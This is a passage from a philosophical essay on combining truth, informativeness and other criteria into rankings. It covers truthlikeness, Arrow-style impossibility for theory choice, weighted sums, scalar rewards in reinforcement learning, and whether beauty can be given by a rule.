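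expected value of accepting h = P(h) − q × M(h)

P(h) is the probability that h is true. M(h) runs from 0 to 1 and is larger the less informative h is, so an answer that rules nothing out has an M of 1. The number q is the weight on information divided by the weight on truth, and it measures the inquirer's boldness.

The geologist can accept one of her three hypotheses, or a weaker answer that leaves two or all three open. If the three hypotheses are equally informative, each has an M of one third.

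| Answer | P | M | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Eruptions | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Sea level | 0.1 | 1/3 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Impact or eruptions | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Impact or sea level | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Eruptions or sea level | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A hypothesis stays in the answer as long as its probability is greater than q times its M. The sea level drops out once q passes 0.3, and the eruptions drop out once it passes 0.9, so the best answer is "impact or eruptions" at q = 0.5 and "impact" at q = 1.

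Levi set an upper limit on boldness. A contradiction has a probability of 0 and, because it rules out everything, an M of 0, so it always scores 0. Leaving all three hypotheses open scores 1 − q. If q were above 1, the geologist would do better to contradict herself than to suspend judgement, so Levi required q to be no more than 1. Within that limit, he allowed inquirers to strike different balances. Two geologists with the same evidence and the same formula can reach different conclusions because they differ in what they value, and so in their choice of q. More evidence about the extinction won't show which of them has the right q, but it can bring their answers together by making one hypothesis so probable that both accept it.

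M also involves a judgement. Suppose the geologist decides that she wants to know which of four craters the asteroid left, and gives each crater a probability of 0.15. She now has six complete answers instead of three. If she treats them as equally informative, each has an M of one sixth. At q = 1, the four craters are just below the threshold of 0.167 and the sea-level answer is further below it, so "eruptions" becomes the best answer. The best answer changes because she is asking a finer question. Her beliefs about the rocks are the same, and she still considers an impact twice as probable as eruptions.

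The formula also leaves out what happens after the geologist accepts an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accepting a less probable and less informative hypothesis might open up a research project that would teach her much more, but Levi's score doesn't include this benefit. She can use the score to choose what to conclude today, but not to determine when she has found out what she wanted to know. Olsson argues that "impact or eruptions" isn't really an answer to her question, since she would go on looking for evidence after accepting it.

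### Closeness to the truth

Judging theories by their probability gives credit only to those that may be exactly true, but many of the best theories in the history of science turned out to be false. If science has nevertheless made progress towards the truth, some false theories must be closer to it than others. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is wrong, but it is surely closer than "nine billion". Yet the Brier score gives the same penalty to someone certain of nine as to someone certain of nine billion.

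Joyce replied to a similar example that a false belief closer to the truth leads a person to more true beliefs. Kepler's belief that the earth's orbit is an ellipse was false, as was Copernicus's belief that it is built from circles, but Kepler's led to more true beliefs about, for example, the earth's changing distance from the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reply because any two complete but false answers to a question have the same number of true consequences and the same number of false ones, so the two answers score the same if every consequence counts equally.

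Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth, in the early 1960s. He proposed that theory A is closer than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and some others, without any additional false ones, or if A lacks some of B's false consequences, without adding any false ones or losing any true ones. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof.

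1. "Nine" implies the truth that there are fewer than a hundred planets, and "nine billion" doesn't.
2. But "nine" also implies "there are fewer than a hundred planets, and there are exactly nine", which is false and doesn't follow from "nine billion". The additional truth brings an additional falsehood with it.
3. "Nine billion" implies the falsehood that there are more than a million planets, and "nine" doesn't.
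4. But "nine billion" also implies "if there are exactly nine planets, there are more than a million". Logicians count this as true because there aren't nine, and it doesn't follow from "nine". Avoiding the falsehood means losing a truth.

The same construction works for any two false theories, so under Popper's definition Newton's physics is no closer to the truth than astrology. Popper responded that a precise definition wasn't necessary, a response that Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) describes as disappointing.

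Later philosophers tried to repair the definition. Some count only relevant consequences, to exclude artificial sentences like those in steps 2 and 4. Others, starting with Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, measure how closely the situations a theory allows resemble the actual one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one error, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. A vaguer forecast allows several kinds of weather, and one way to score it is to average their errors. "Cold and dry" allows wind (two errors) or no wind (three), so its distance from the truth is 2.5, less than the distance of 3 for "cold, dry and still".

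Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure also rewards a forecast for being specific. It averages the distance from the truth to the nearest situation the forecast allows with the total distance to all the situations it allows. "Cold and dry" scores 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" scores 3, so the order reverses. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both measures, and no argument for either that everyone accepts.

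Miller raised a deeper problem. He called weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words can describe every state of the weather the old ones can. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is hot, minnesotan and arizonan in the new words. But switching to the new words can change the number of errors in each forecast.

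| Forecast | Errors | Same forecast in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

In the new words, the forecast that was closest to the truth is the furthest from it. The new words are defined from the old ones, but that doesn't make them artificial, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan". A realist can answer that some words pick out real divisions in nature and others don't, and that scientists may discover which do. Tichý answered that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. If he is right, Miller's contradiction disappears, but people who use different concepts may be unable to compare how close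 they are to the truth.

Closeness to the truth can still serve as an objective for someone who has fixed a vocabulary and a measure. She can estimate it without knowing the truth by working out how close a theory would be under each possibility and averaging the results, weighted by probability. But learning something true can take her further from the truth. Suppose there are 8 planets, and she believes there are either 7 or 100. If she learns that there are more than 7, she will conclude that there are 100, which is much further from 8 than her earlier belief was on average.

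### Which truths matter

A monist who relies on real divisions in nature can also use them to say which truths are important. On this view, the significant truths are those about fundamental kinds and laws, regardless of what people care about. That would explain why truths about physics matter more than truths about café menus, but it fits much of science poorly. People have good reasons to want to know the cause of a particular extinction or the structure of a particular virus, though neither is a law of nature.

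In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argues that the significance of a scientific question depends on human interests. He compares scientific theories to maps. A street map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, and which one is better depends on whether the user wants to find a restaurant or dig a tunnel. Kitcher thinks there is no ideal atlas containing all the maps worth having regardless of who uses them. Some scientific questions are significant because of people's practical needs or curiosity, and others because their answers would help answer those questions. He therefore proposes that research should pursue the questions that well-informed representatives of different points of view would choose after discussing one another's needs.

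On Kitcher's view, people's interests can determine whether they study an extinction, but not which explanation of it is true. Truth could therefore still be the only thing that makes an answer good. But his view undermines the idea that truth alone could rank all research, because a paper's value also depends on what its readers want to know, and readers differ.

### Understanding through false models

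Scientists often use models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules take up space and do attract one another, but the model shows clearly why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. Catherine Elgin concludes from cases like this that the fundamental aim of inquiry is understanding, which doesn't have to consist even mostly of true beliefs. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that idealisations, which are assumptions made without regard to whether they are true, occur throughout science, and that scientists frequently make no effort to remove them. A model can help people grasp a causal pattern because it misrepresents everything that would obscure the pattern.

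A veritist can reply that physicists who use the gas law believe, correctly, that a thin gas behaves almost as it would if its molecules were points. They don't believe that the molecules are points. Pritchard argues more generally that people want to understand the truth because they care about the truth, and understanding is how they make sure they have it. He compares them to a chef who tastes her food to find out whether it is delicious. Her tasting doesn't show that she has a second goal besides making delicious food.

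The veritist's point about the physicist seems right to me, because if she had no true beliefs about how gases behave, it is hard to see what she would have understood. But truth alone doesn't determine which model is better. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size and attraction of molecules, and it is usually more accurate. Someone may still learn more from the simpler law about why pressure rises with temperature, but that law can't explain why a gas turns into a liquid when it cools, because an ideal gas never does. Which model is better depends on the question, so a veritist still needs to say which truths she wants the model to convey.

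### One complete account or several

Popper's target for science was what he called the Truth, the set of all true sentences in a given language. Many monists expect science to approach something like this, a single complete account of the world. Scientific pluralists think a subject may need several accounts, each right for a different purpose, that no single account will replace.

Helen Longino defends pluralism in *Studying Human Behavior* (2013) by comparing research programmes on aggression and sexuality. Behaviour geneticists estimate how much of the variation in a population comes from genetic differences and how much from environmental ones. Researchers who study upbringing compare kinds of environment that the geneticists may group together, and neuroscientists look for causes in the brain. Each programme divides up the possible causes in its own way and holds constant some of what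 the others study. Longino argues that their results therefore don't fit together into one complete explanation, and that it is a mistake to ask which programme is correct.

Hasok Chang recommends in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that scientists deliberately maintain several systems of knowledge in the same field. He argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, too early, and that keeping it might have helped them develop ideas about chemical energy sooner. This is hard to test because it is a claim about a history that did not happen.

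The monist replies that if two accounts are both true, the account that combines them is also true, and if they contradict each other, at least one is partly false. Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid, and chemists treat it as a collection of molecules. Water can't literally be both, but the engineers' account is consistent with the chemists' if it is limited to the claim that water behaves like a continuous fluid at scales much larger than a molecule. Many accounts that seem to conflict could belong to one complete account if they were restated with their limits.

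I think this argument succeeds against anyone who says that contradictory accounts can both be strictly true, but pluralists don't have to say that. They can answer that the complete account is complete only relative to a language, that there may be no final list of concepts for that language to contain, and that no human could use a complete account anyway. Scientists choose between incomplete accounts, and agreeing that there is one complete truth doesn't settle how to rank the incomplete ones.

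For example, if the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "hot" is true but gives little information, while "cold, rainy and windy" is false but gets two things right. On Hilpinen's definition, one forecast is closer to the truth than another only if its nearest and furthest possibilities are both at least as close to the truth as the other's, and at least one is closer. "Hot" allows the actual weather but also weather that differs from it in two ways, while the other forecast always has exactly one error, so neither is closer. Averaging the errors makes the forecasts equal, and Niiniluoto's measure ranks the false one higher. The false forecast would be more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the true one to someone deciding whether to light a fire.

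## Whether several criteria can be combined into one ranking

Scientists who have to choose between incomplete theories usually judge them by several standards at once. In a 1977 essay, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", Thomas Kuhn listed five that he thought scientists share.

- Accuracy: the theory's predictions agree with observations and experiments.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
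- Scope: it explains more than the facts that first prompted it.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to connections they had missed.

Kuhn gave two reasons why these criteria don't settle which theory is best. The first is that they are ambiguous. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work. The second is that the criteria conflict, and Kuhn saw no progress towards an agreed way of weighting them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats the conflict as the more basic problem. An astronomer can remove the ambiguity by splitting simplicity into economy of mathematics and ease of calculation, but then has to decide how much each one matters.

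Kuhn concluded that there is no unique algorithm for choosing a theory. Two scientists with the same evidence and the same five criteria may weight the criteria differently and choose different theories, without either being irrational. Kuhn's problem was that too many rules are acceptable, whereas Okasha's argument, if it is right, leads to the worse result that no rule is acceptable.

### From voters to criteria

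The argument adapts a voting theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Okasha replaces voters with criteria and candidates with theories. Each criterion ranks the theories, with ties allowed, and a rule combines those rankings into one overall ranking, which must be complete and transitive. Arrow's four conditions then become the following.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
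- Weak Pareto: a theory that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose preference for one theory over another always decides their overall order.

Each condition looks reasonable by itself, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four when there are at least three options.

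The obvious rule is to rank one theory above another if it is better on more criteria. Suppose a geologist ranks three explanations of an extinction as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Impact | Eruptions | Sea level |
| Simplicity | Eruptions | Sea level | Impact |
| Scope | Sea level | Impact | Eruptions |

The impact theory beats the eruption theory on accuracy and scope. The eruption theory beats the sea-level theory on accuracy and simplicity. But the sea-level theory beats the impact theory on simplicity and scope, so no theory ranks first when each pair is decided by who wins on more criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this pattern to the Marquis de Condorcet, who found it in voting in 1785.

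The geologist could avoid the circle by giving each theory three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. All three theories in the table would then tie on six points. However, this method breaks the independence condition. Suppose accuracy ranks the theories impact, eruptions, sea level, while simplicity and scope both rank them eruptions, impact, sea level. The eruption theory leads the impact theory by 8 points to 7. If new data move the sea-level theory up to second on accuracy, the eruption theory drops to 7 points and ties with the impact theory, although every criterion still orders those two as before. With four options, such a change can even reverse the order of two others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for an election. A defender might treat the number of theories ranked between two others as a sign of how far apart they are, although that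 number depends on which theories somebody happened to propose.

More sophisticated rules also fail, and a case with only two criteria, accuracy and simplicity, shows why. Suppose such a rule ranks the impact theory above the eruption theory when the impact theory is more accurate but the eruption theory is simpler.

1. By independence, the rule must do the same whenever the two criteria disagree in this way about these two theories, wherever the sea-level theory comes.
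2. Now let accuracy rank the theories impact, eruptions, sea level, and let simplicity rank them eruptions, sea level, impact. The impact theory ranks above the eruption theory by step 1. The eruption theory ranks above the sea-level theory because it is better on both criteria.
3. By transitivity, the impact theory ranks above the sea-level theory, although the sea-level theory is simpler. Accuracy has now decided a second pair.
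4. Similar steps with other rankings extend this to every pair, so accuracy is a dictator.

If the rule had followed simplicity at the start, simplicity would have become the dictator. Declaring a tie doesn't help, because if the impact and eruption theories tied in step 2, the impact theory would still rank above the sea-level theory, and step 4 would contradict the tie.

### Living with the conditions

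Arrow's result doesn't apply to a choice between two theories, and Kuhn's examples were mostly pairs, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But scientists often choose among more than two. Okasha mentions that climate researchers compare many models, and that a correlation has three usual explanations (x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both).

An empiricist might accept accuracy as the dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. This rule meets the other three conditions, but it ranks bad theories highly when measurements contain errors. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every data point, but it then fits the errors too and predicts new observations badly. Someone who cares only about long-run accuracy therefore has a reason to accept a less accurate fit to existing data.

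Another option is to leave gaps in the overall ranking by placing one theory above another only if the first dominates the second. This rule would never produce a circular ranking, and it suits anyone who thinks that some theories are on a par. But it couldn't rank Ptolemy's theory against Copernicus's.

*Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. Voters can change their minds about two candidates, but if simplicity means having fewer adjustable numbers, a straight line is simpler than a parabola whatever the data. A rule for combining criteria therefore doesn't need to handle rankings in which the parabola is simpler. Morreau builds a model of science with seven theories, two criteria (fit to data and simplicity) and 511 possible sets of data. Because simplicity orders the theories in only one way, the model allows at most 511 combinations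 of rankings. Unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, concedes that he had overlooked this point. But he replies that Arrow's condition is much stronger than the impossibility requires, so removing it doesn't show that an acceptable rule exists. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties, where one criterion's ranking is fixed and the other's can vary. Some rules then meet the remaining conditions, but among any three theories there is at least one pair whose order a single criterion always decides. For example, a rule could always put the simplest of three theories first and let accuracy order the other two. Neither criterion would dictate the order of every pair, but the simplest theory would win however badly it fitted the data. Morreau's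 objection defeats the original argument, but he also proves a variant of Arrow's theorem that does apply within his model, and leaves open whether it applies to real science.

### More than an order

Ranking theories on each criterion leaves out how much better one theory is than another. A theory that is slightly simpler than its rival and far less accurate gets the same two ranks as one that is far simpler and slightly less accurate. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result depends on leaving out this kind of information, and Okasha applies Sen's result to theories.

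Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities using evidence, is his clearest example. It ranks hypotheses by multiplying the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.2 for the impact theory, and 0.3 and 0.5 for the eruption theory. The products are 0.12 and 0.15, so the eruption theory ranks higher. If the eruption theory's second probability were 0.3 instead of 0.5, its product would be 0.09 and the impact theory would rank higher. Each criterion orders the two theories the same way in both cases, so a rule that used only the orders couldn't tell the cases apart.

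Sen found that even when we know how far apart the theories are on each criterion, the impossibility remains unless differences on one criterion can also be compared with differences on another. Simplicity and accuracy have no common unit, but percentage differences can be compared if each criterion has a true zero and no negative values, as length does. Suppose one theory has 10 per cent less scope than another and is 15 per cent more accurate. Multiplying scope by accuracy puts it ahead, since 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035. The result is the same whatever units the geologist uses for either criterion.

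Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that such measurements are available in most cases that matter. Statisticians can count the adjustable parameters in a model, but the competing theories in the 1940s debate over whether genes consist of protein or DNA had none to count. Lavoisier's oxygen theory may have been more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory, but it makes no sense to ask whether that difference was larger than the one between Aristotle's theory of motion and Nicole Oresme's medieval theory. If a scientist can measure one criterion but only rank theories by another, Stegenga thinks she must reduce the measurements to ranks before combining the two.

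Okasha replies that he and Stegenga barely disagree, since he had claimed only that the richer information is sometimes available. But he rejects Stegenga's claim that criteria must share a scale, because comparing percentages doesn't require one. His reply holds for statistical models but helps little with Kuhn's own examples, because nobody knows what half as much fruitfulness would be.

Even where the information exists, it allows more than one way to combine the criteria. Multiplying scope by accuracy meets Sen's versions of Arrow's conditions, but so does multiplying scope by the square of accuracy, which can rank theories differently. Okasha acknowledges that escaping Arrow's problem in this way may lead back to Kuhn's problem of having several acceptable rules and no single correct one. Bayesians have arguments for their own formula, but two Bayesians may still start from different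 probabilities and reach different rankings.

### Grades instead of ranks

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) looks for something between ranks and measurements by having scientists give each theory a grade, such as Very Good or Fair, on each criterion, using the same scale for every criterion. The grades have an order, but adding or averaging them makes no sense. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (2015) had already proposed giving such verdicts numerical scores, which produces a complete ranking that meets suitably revised versions of Arrow's conditions.

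Boyer-Kassem objects that the numbers are arbitrary. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades the two systems on three criteria.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

If Very Good is worth 7 points, Good 5, Fair 3 and Bad 0, Ptolemy beats Copernicus 13 to 12. If Very Good is worth 9 and the other values stay the same, Copernicus wins 14 to 13. The grades don't determine which point values are right.

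His preferred rule, Majority Judgment, comes from work by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki on ranking wines and political candidates. It gives each theory its median grade. Both theories have a median of Good, so the rule compares the grades on either side of the median and ranks higher the theory whose grades are higher or closer together. Ptolemy's Good and Fair are closer together than Copernicus's Very Good and Bad, so Ptolemy wins. If simplicity counts double, the grades around the middle become Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

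Boyer-Kassem defends Majority Judgment by setting out eight conditions, including transitivity and a version of independence, which infinitely many rules for grades satisfy. He then adds a ninth to limit the effect of mistakes. If theory A ranks above theory B overall, exaggerating the grades on a criterion that favours B should neither raise B's overall grade nor lower A's. No rule meets this condition for every pair of theories. If the condition applies only to pairs in which the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other, Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets all nine.

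Grades improve on ranks, but a common scale requires the comparison that Stegenga thinks is usually missing. The astronomer has to know that Good for accuracy is as high as Good for simplicity. Taking the median also suits theories less well than wine, because a theory graded Bad for accuracy and Very Good on Kuhn's other four criteria would get a Very Good overall. Giving accuracy more weight doesn't fully solve this. If it has less than half the total weight, the other criteria still determine the overall grade when they agree, and if it has more than half, it alone determines the grade.

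When several scientists grade theories on several criteria, the order in which their grades are combined can change which theory wins. One procedure works out an overall grade from each scientist and then takes the median. The other finds the median grade on each criterion and then combines the criteria. In Boyer-Kassem's example, with three scientists and three criteria, one theory gets an overall Good from two of the scientists but a median of Good on only one criterion, so it wins under the first procedure. The other theory gets an overall Good from one scientist but a median of Good on two criteria, so it wins under the second. Boyer-Kassem recommends the first procedure, because the scientists may not mean the same thing by "simplicity". He presents the framework as a precise version of Kuhn's thesis, and the example of the two astronomies supports him, since the winner depends on a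 weight that isn't among the grades.

### The blind spot of weighted sums

People who need one number from several criteria most often use a weighted sum. Suppose three projects score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for accuracy and originality. The balanced project is undominated, since neither of the others is at least as good on both criteria, but no weights will select it. If accuracy has weight *w* and originality 1 − *w*, the three totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). The first and last add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is more than the balanced project's 4. As *w* rises past one half, the winner switches from the purely original project to the purely accurate one.

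The balanced project, (4, 4), loses under every weighting because the point halfway between the two extreme projects, (5, 5), is better on both criteria. No project has those scores, but for any weights, at least one of the extreme projects has a weighted sum at least as high as that point's. If the balanced project scored (6, 6) instead, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. A laboratory that searched for good projects by varying the weights would therefore miss undominated projects such as (4, 4), however many weights it tried.

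A different formula can rank the balanced project first. Multiplying each project's two scores gives 0, 16 and 0, and taking the smaller score gives 0, 4 and 0. Failing to pick the balanced project is therefore a limitation of weighted sums, not of single scores in general. But these two formulas can disagree. A project scoring (2, 10) beats the balanced one by 20 to 16 if the scores are multiplied, but loses by 2 to 4 if only the smaller score counts. Someone therefore has to decide how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on the other.

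Whether a weighted sum overlooks the balanced project also depends on what the scores measure. If they only rank the projects on each criterion, the editor can replace every 4 with a 6 without changing either ranking, and the balanced project then wins with equal weights. The claim that a weighted sum overlooks it makes sense only if going from 0 to 4 is a smaller improvement than going from 4 to 10.

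### Where the weights come from

Written out in full, the schematic formula for the value of a scientific test in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* is:

value = αΔPrediction + βΔCausality + ηΔExplanation + ρΔNovelty + ζΔInformation − λCost − κRisk

Each Δ is an improvement, for example in how well the system predicts observations, and each Greek letter before a term is a weight for how much that term matters. The best policy for choosing tests has the highest expected total over time, where a further factor can discount later tests.

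The ratio of the weight λ to the weight α determines how much predictions must improve to justify another pound of cost, and λ has to be a thousand times larger if cost is measured in thousands of pounds. Calling prediction and cost "equally important" is therefore meaningless without stating the units. The terms also overlap. A test that reveals what causes a disease will probably improve prediction and explanation too, so the formula may count the same discovery several times. And because the formula is a weighted sum, it can fail to select a test that does moderately well on every term.

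One way to find the weights is to ask a scientist which trades she would accept. If she would give up at most two units of novelty for one of prediction, then the weight on prediction, α, should be twice the weight on novelty, ρ. Her answers show what she values, but they don't give a colleague with other priorities a reason to adopt the same weights. Her answers may also change with the amounts, since the first improvement in prediction may be worth more to her than the tenth.

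A better justification is to derive the weights from a further aim, as statisticians have done to choose between models. Okasha discusses the Akaike criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts 1 for each adjustable parameter. Hirotugu Akaike based this penalty on a proof rather than a taste for simplicity. He showed that, under certain assumptions, it corrects for a model's tendency to fit errors in the data, so that the score estimates how well the model will predict new data.

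Gideon Schwarz derived a different penalty in 1978 by trying to find the most probable model. His penalty for each adjustable number is half the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 2.3 for 100 points. Suppose that, with 100 points, a straight line with two adjustable numbers has a log-probability of −50 and a parabola with three has −48. Subtracting the penalties gives about −54.6 for the line and −54.9 for the parabola, so the line ranks slightly higher.

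| Model | Akaike score | Schwarz score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −52 | −54.6 |
| Parabola | −51 | −54.9 |

The parabola does better on Akaike's score and the line on Schwarz's. The two scores weight simplicity differently because they serve different aims, so even well-founded weights can disagree. Each weight can be calculated because simplicity matters only as a means to the score's aim. If explanation and novelty are valuable for their own sake, as a pluralist may think, there is no further aim from which to derive their relative weights.

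### One reward for every goal

The same problems arise in reinforcement learning, where researchers dispute the reward hypothesis that one number can express any goal. In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs perception to find nuts and memory to recover the ones it buried. Even if maximising a reward does produce these abilities, it doesn't follow that some reward correctly ranks theories or poems.

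Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the reward should keep objectives separate, partly because a weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs between them. They also argued that people's priorities change, and that a program that has learned about each objective separately can adapt more easily than one that has learned only about their total.

A single reward can also combine criteria in ways other than a weighted sum. Suppose a program runs one experiment a day, each adding points to a project's accuracy or originality, and the finished project's value is the smaller of the two totals. A reward based only on the day's points cannot express this goal, because a point of originality helps only when originality has the lower total. But if the program keeps track of both totals, the reward can be each day's increase in the smaller one, and these increases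 add up to the project's final value.

Bowling and colleagues' conditions for such a reward go beyond completeness and transitivity. They include one about how an earlier event affects the value of what follows, and two about chance:

- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then a gamble between X and some third result is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

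Someone who gives accuracy absolute priority breaks the continuity condition, because she would not accept even a tiny chance of a less accurate result in return for more originality.

The three projects illustrate independence. If a funder values a finished project by its smaller score, the projects are worth 0, 4 and 0, and a reward can equal those values. But she might instead judge a policy by its average accuracy and average originality, and want the smaller average to be as high as possible. She would then prefer tossing a coin between the two extreme projects, which gives averages of 5 and 5, to choosing the balanced project, which gives 4 and 4, and she would rank either extreme project last. No reward can represent these preferences, because the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between the rewards of the two extreme projects and so can't be higher than both.

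Later work has generalised this limit. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that rewards that depend only on the current step cannot express most goals that combine several objectives, apart from those that amount to a weighted sum. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and argued that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

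A defender of the single number can answer that the funder has described her results too narrowly. If she pays for a hundred projects, she can fund fifty of each extreme kind instead of tossing a coin. That gives her totals of 500 for accuracy and 500 for originality, while a hundred balanced projects would give her 400 of each. She can then express her goal as one number, the smaller of the two totals, but that number scores the whole set of projects. If she scored each project separately by the same rule, every extreme project would get a 0 and she would fund a hundred balanced ones.

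## Whether beauty, interest or creativity can be given by a rule

Anyone who combines criteria needs a grade or score on each one. A geologist can measure how well a theory predicts her data, but no instrument measures the grace of a drawing or how interesting a theorem is. If a rule could pick out beautiful, interesting or creative work from features that anyone can check, the specification claim might hold for art as well as for batteries. Philosophers have argued about such rules since the eighteenth century, and mathematicians and computer scientists have more recently proposed formulas.

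### Proof and good judges

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant denied that anyone can prove a thing beautiful. A proof would need a principle that everything with certain features is beautiful, and then show that a poem has those features. Kant thought such a proof impossible because a person who judges a poem beautiful must feel pleasure in it herself, and no argument can give her that pleasure. A diner may hear that a dish contains only ingredients he likes, but he still has to taste it to know whether he likes it. If a play follows all the critics' rules but gives Kant no pleasure, he would rather suppose that the rules are wrong, or don't apply, than change his mind.

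Kant thought that someone who calls a flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, while someone who merely likes its smell doesn't. He also counted lasting agreement between ages and nations as weak evidence that human taste has a common basis. He accepted that people can generalise from their judgements and say that all tulips are beautiful, although he wouldn't call that a judgement of taste. So his argument is that a rule can't prove a poem is beautiful to someone who doesn't find it so, but a rule might still predict which poems people will find beautiful.

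David Hume had given rules a larger role in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought the rules of composition were generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. In his view, the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers through his clear and inventive writing, even though he breaks these rules with improbable plots and constant interruptions. If the interruptions gave pleasure, they wouldn't be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

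Hume gave some people's pleasure more weight than others'. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and no prejudice. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Rules can prove a good critic right, as the key did for the tasters, but the tasters were right before anyone found it. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* counts the general rules as a second standard in Hume's essay and examines how the two standards are related.

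Hume's standard of taste would be circular if good critics were simply the people who admire good works. He answers that whether a critic has practice or prejudices is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This answer works less well for delicacy, because he tests it partly by asking whether the critic responds to qualities that established models have already shown to be pleasing.

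Even ideal critics will differ without any of them being at fault. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could settle which preference is right. Many pairs of poems therefore remain unranked because the critics disagree, as happens with the sets of scoring functions that philosophers use to represent parity. Hume was confident about extreme cases. He thought the essayist Joseph Addison was as far above John Bunyan as a mountain is above a molehill. Many later readers would put Bunyan first, so even a verdict that seems obvious may not last.

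### What a description can't guarantee

Hume's rules connect the features of a poem with the pleasure it gives. Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) examines an earlier step, from plain features such as colour and shape to qualities such as grace and delicacy. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but some people can't see that it is delicate. The vase is delicate because of its colour and curves, but Sibley argued that no description of them, however full, guarantees that it is delicate.

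- "Square" has an exact definition. Four equal sides and four right angles are always enough.
- "Intelligent" has no complete definition, but skill at chess always counts for it and never against it, and someone with enough such skills is undeniably intelligent.
- "Contract" applies whenever there is an offer and an acceptance, unless something such as fraud cancels it.

"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. Delicate things typically have pale colours and slim, light forms, but so do insipid ones. The same pale colour can make one picture delicate and spoil another. Sibley accepted only negative rules, for example that a picture can't be garish if it consists of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background.

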